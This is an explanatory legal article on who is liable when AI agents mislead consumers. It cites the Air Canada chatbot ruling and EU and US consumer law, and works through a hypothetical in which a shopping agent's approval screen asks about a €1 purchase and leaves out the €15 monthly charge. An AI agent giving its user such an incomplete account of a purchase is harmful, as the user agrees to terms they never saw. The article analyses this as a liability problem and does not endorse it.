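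A company can't easily avoid responsibility for what its software tells customers. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Britain's competition regulator told businesses in guidance published in March that consumer law applies to the conduct of AI agents in the same way as to that of people.

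European law is less settled. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), by the law professor Christoph Busch, points out that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer. When an order creates a duty to pay, the consumer must explicitly acknowledge that duty, and it is unresolved whether an agent can do this for them. Busch suggests building the required information and consent into the protocols that agents use to buy things. For instance, a protocol such as AP2 could refuse any subscription that lacks a field for the recurring price.

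### A missing monthly charge

Suppose a user asks an agent for more photo storage. The seller's page clearly states that a plan costs €1 for the first month and €15 a month after that, until the customer cancels. The agent reads the page, then generates an approval screen that asks "Buy 1 TB of photo storage for €1?" No person wrote the question or designed the screen. The user approves, the agent completes the checkout, and the user pays €166 over the first year.

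| Law | Status | Who could be liable, or bound |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force | Nobody for the charge itself; whoever relied on the click as consent to use data |
| DSA, Article 25 | In force | A marketplace that built the agent into its platform, unless the exclusion for consumer law applies |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | The agent's provider; the seller, if the agent is its own |
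| EU Consumer Rights Directive | In force | The seller, if the agent's click isn't a valid acknowledgment |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | The agent's provider, but €166 is probably not significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 | Nobody, since a shopping agent is not normally high-risk |
| FTC Act and ROSCA | In force | The agent's provider for the omission; the seller for charging without informed consent |
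| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | In force in 49 states | The user, who is probably bound to the seller |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Proposal | The agent's provider |

The seller has the best defense, because its page disclosed the charge and it had no control over the agent's summary. But the Consumer Rights Directive and ROSCA both concern the consumer's consent, and this consumer never saw the monthly price. If a court held that the agent's click couldn't count as the user's, an honest seller would lose its subscription because of another company's software. If the click did count, the user would be bound by terms that only the agent had read. European consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, but here the first €15 charge comes after about a month.

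The agent's provider is the more natural target for a claim, since its software left the recurring price out of the summary. Under the 2005 directive, the provider could argue that it wasn't promoting or selling the storage, so its summary wasn't a commercial practice connected with the sale. That argument is weaker if the provider earns a commission, and would be hard to sustain if the seller ran the agent. In the United States, omitting a recurring price looks like a clear case of deception, but the FTC rarely pursues a single mistake and consumers can't sue under the FTC Act. A user would have to rely on state consumer law or the contract with the provider, whose terms may limit its liability.

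A claim against the model's developer is less promising. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses such as the cost of the subscription. The directive might apply if the agent had deleted the user's family photos.

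The Digital Fairness Act would make the case simpler. Article 26 would require the screen to show the price, which would presumably include the €15. A breach of the article would be unfair in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to show that the omission changed the user's decision.

Under any of these laws, the user would still have to show what the screen said, and the question about photo storage appeared only once, on one person's phone. The GDPR requires a company to be able to prove that users consented to the use of their data, so the company has a reason to save the screen. But a provider facing a claim over a purchase may prefer not to have a copy.
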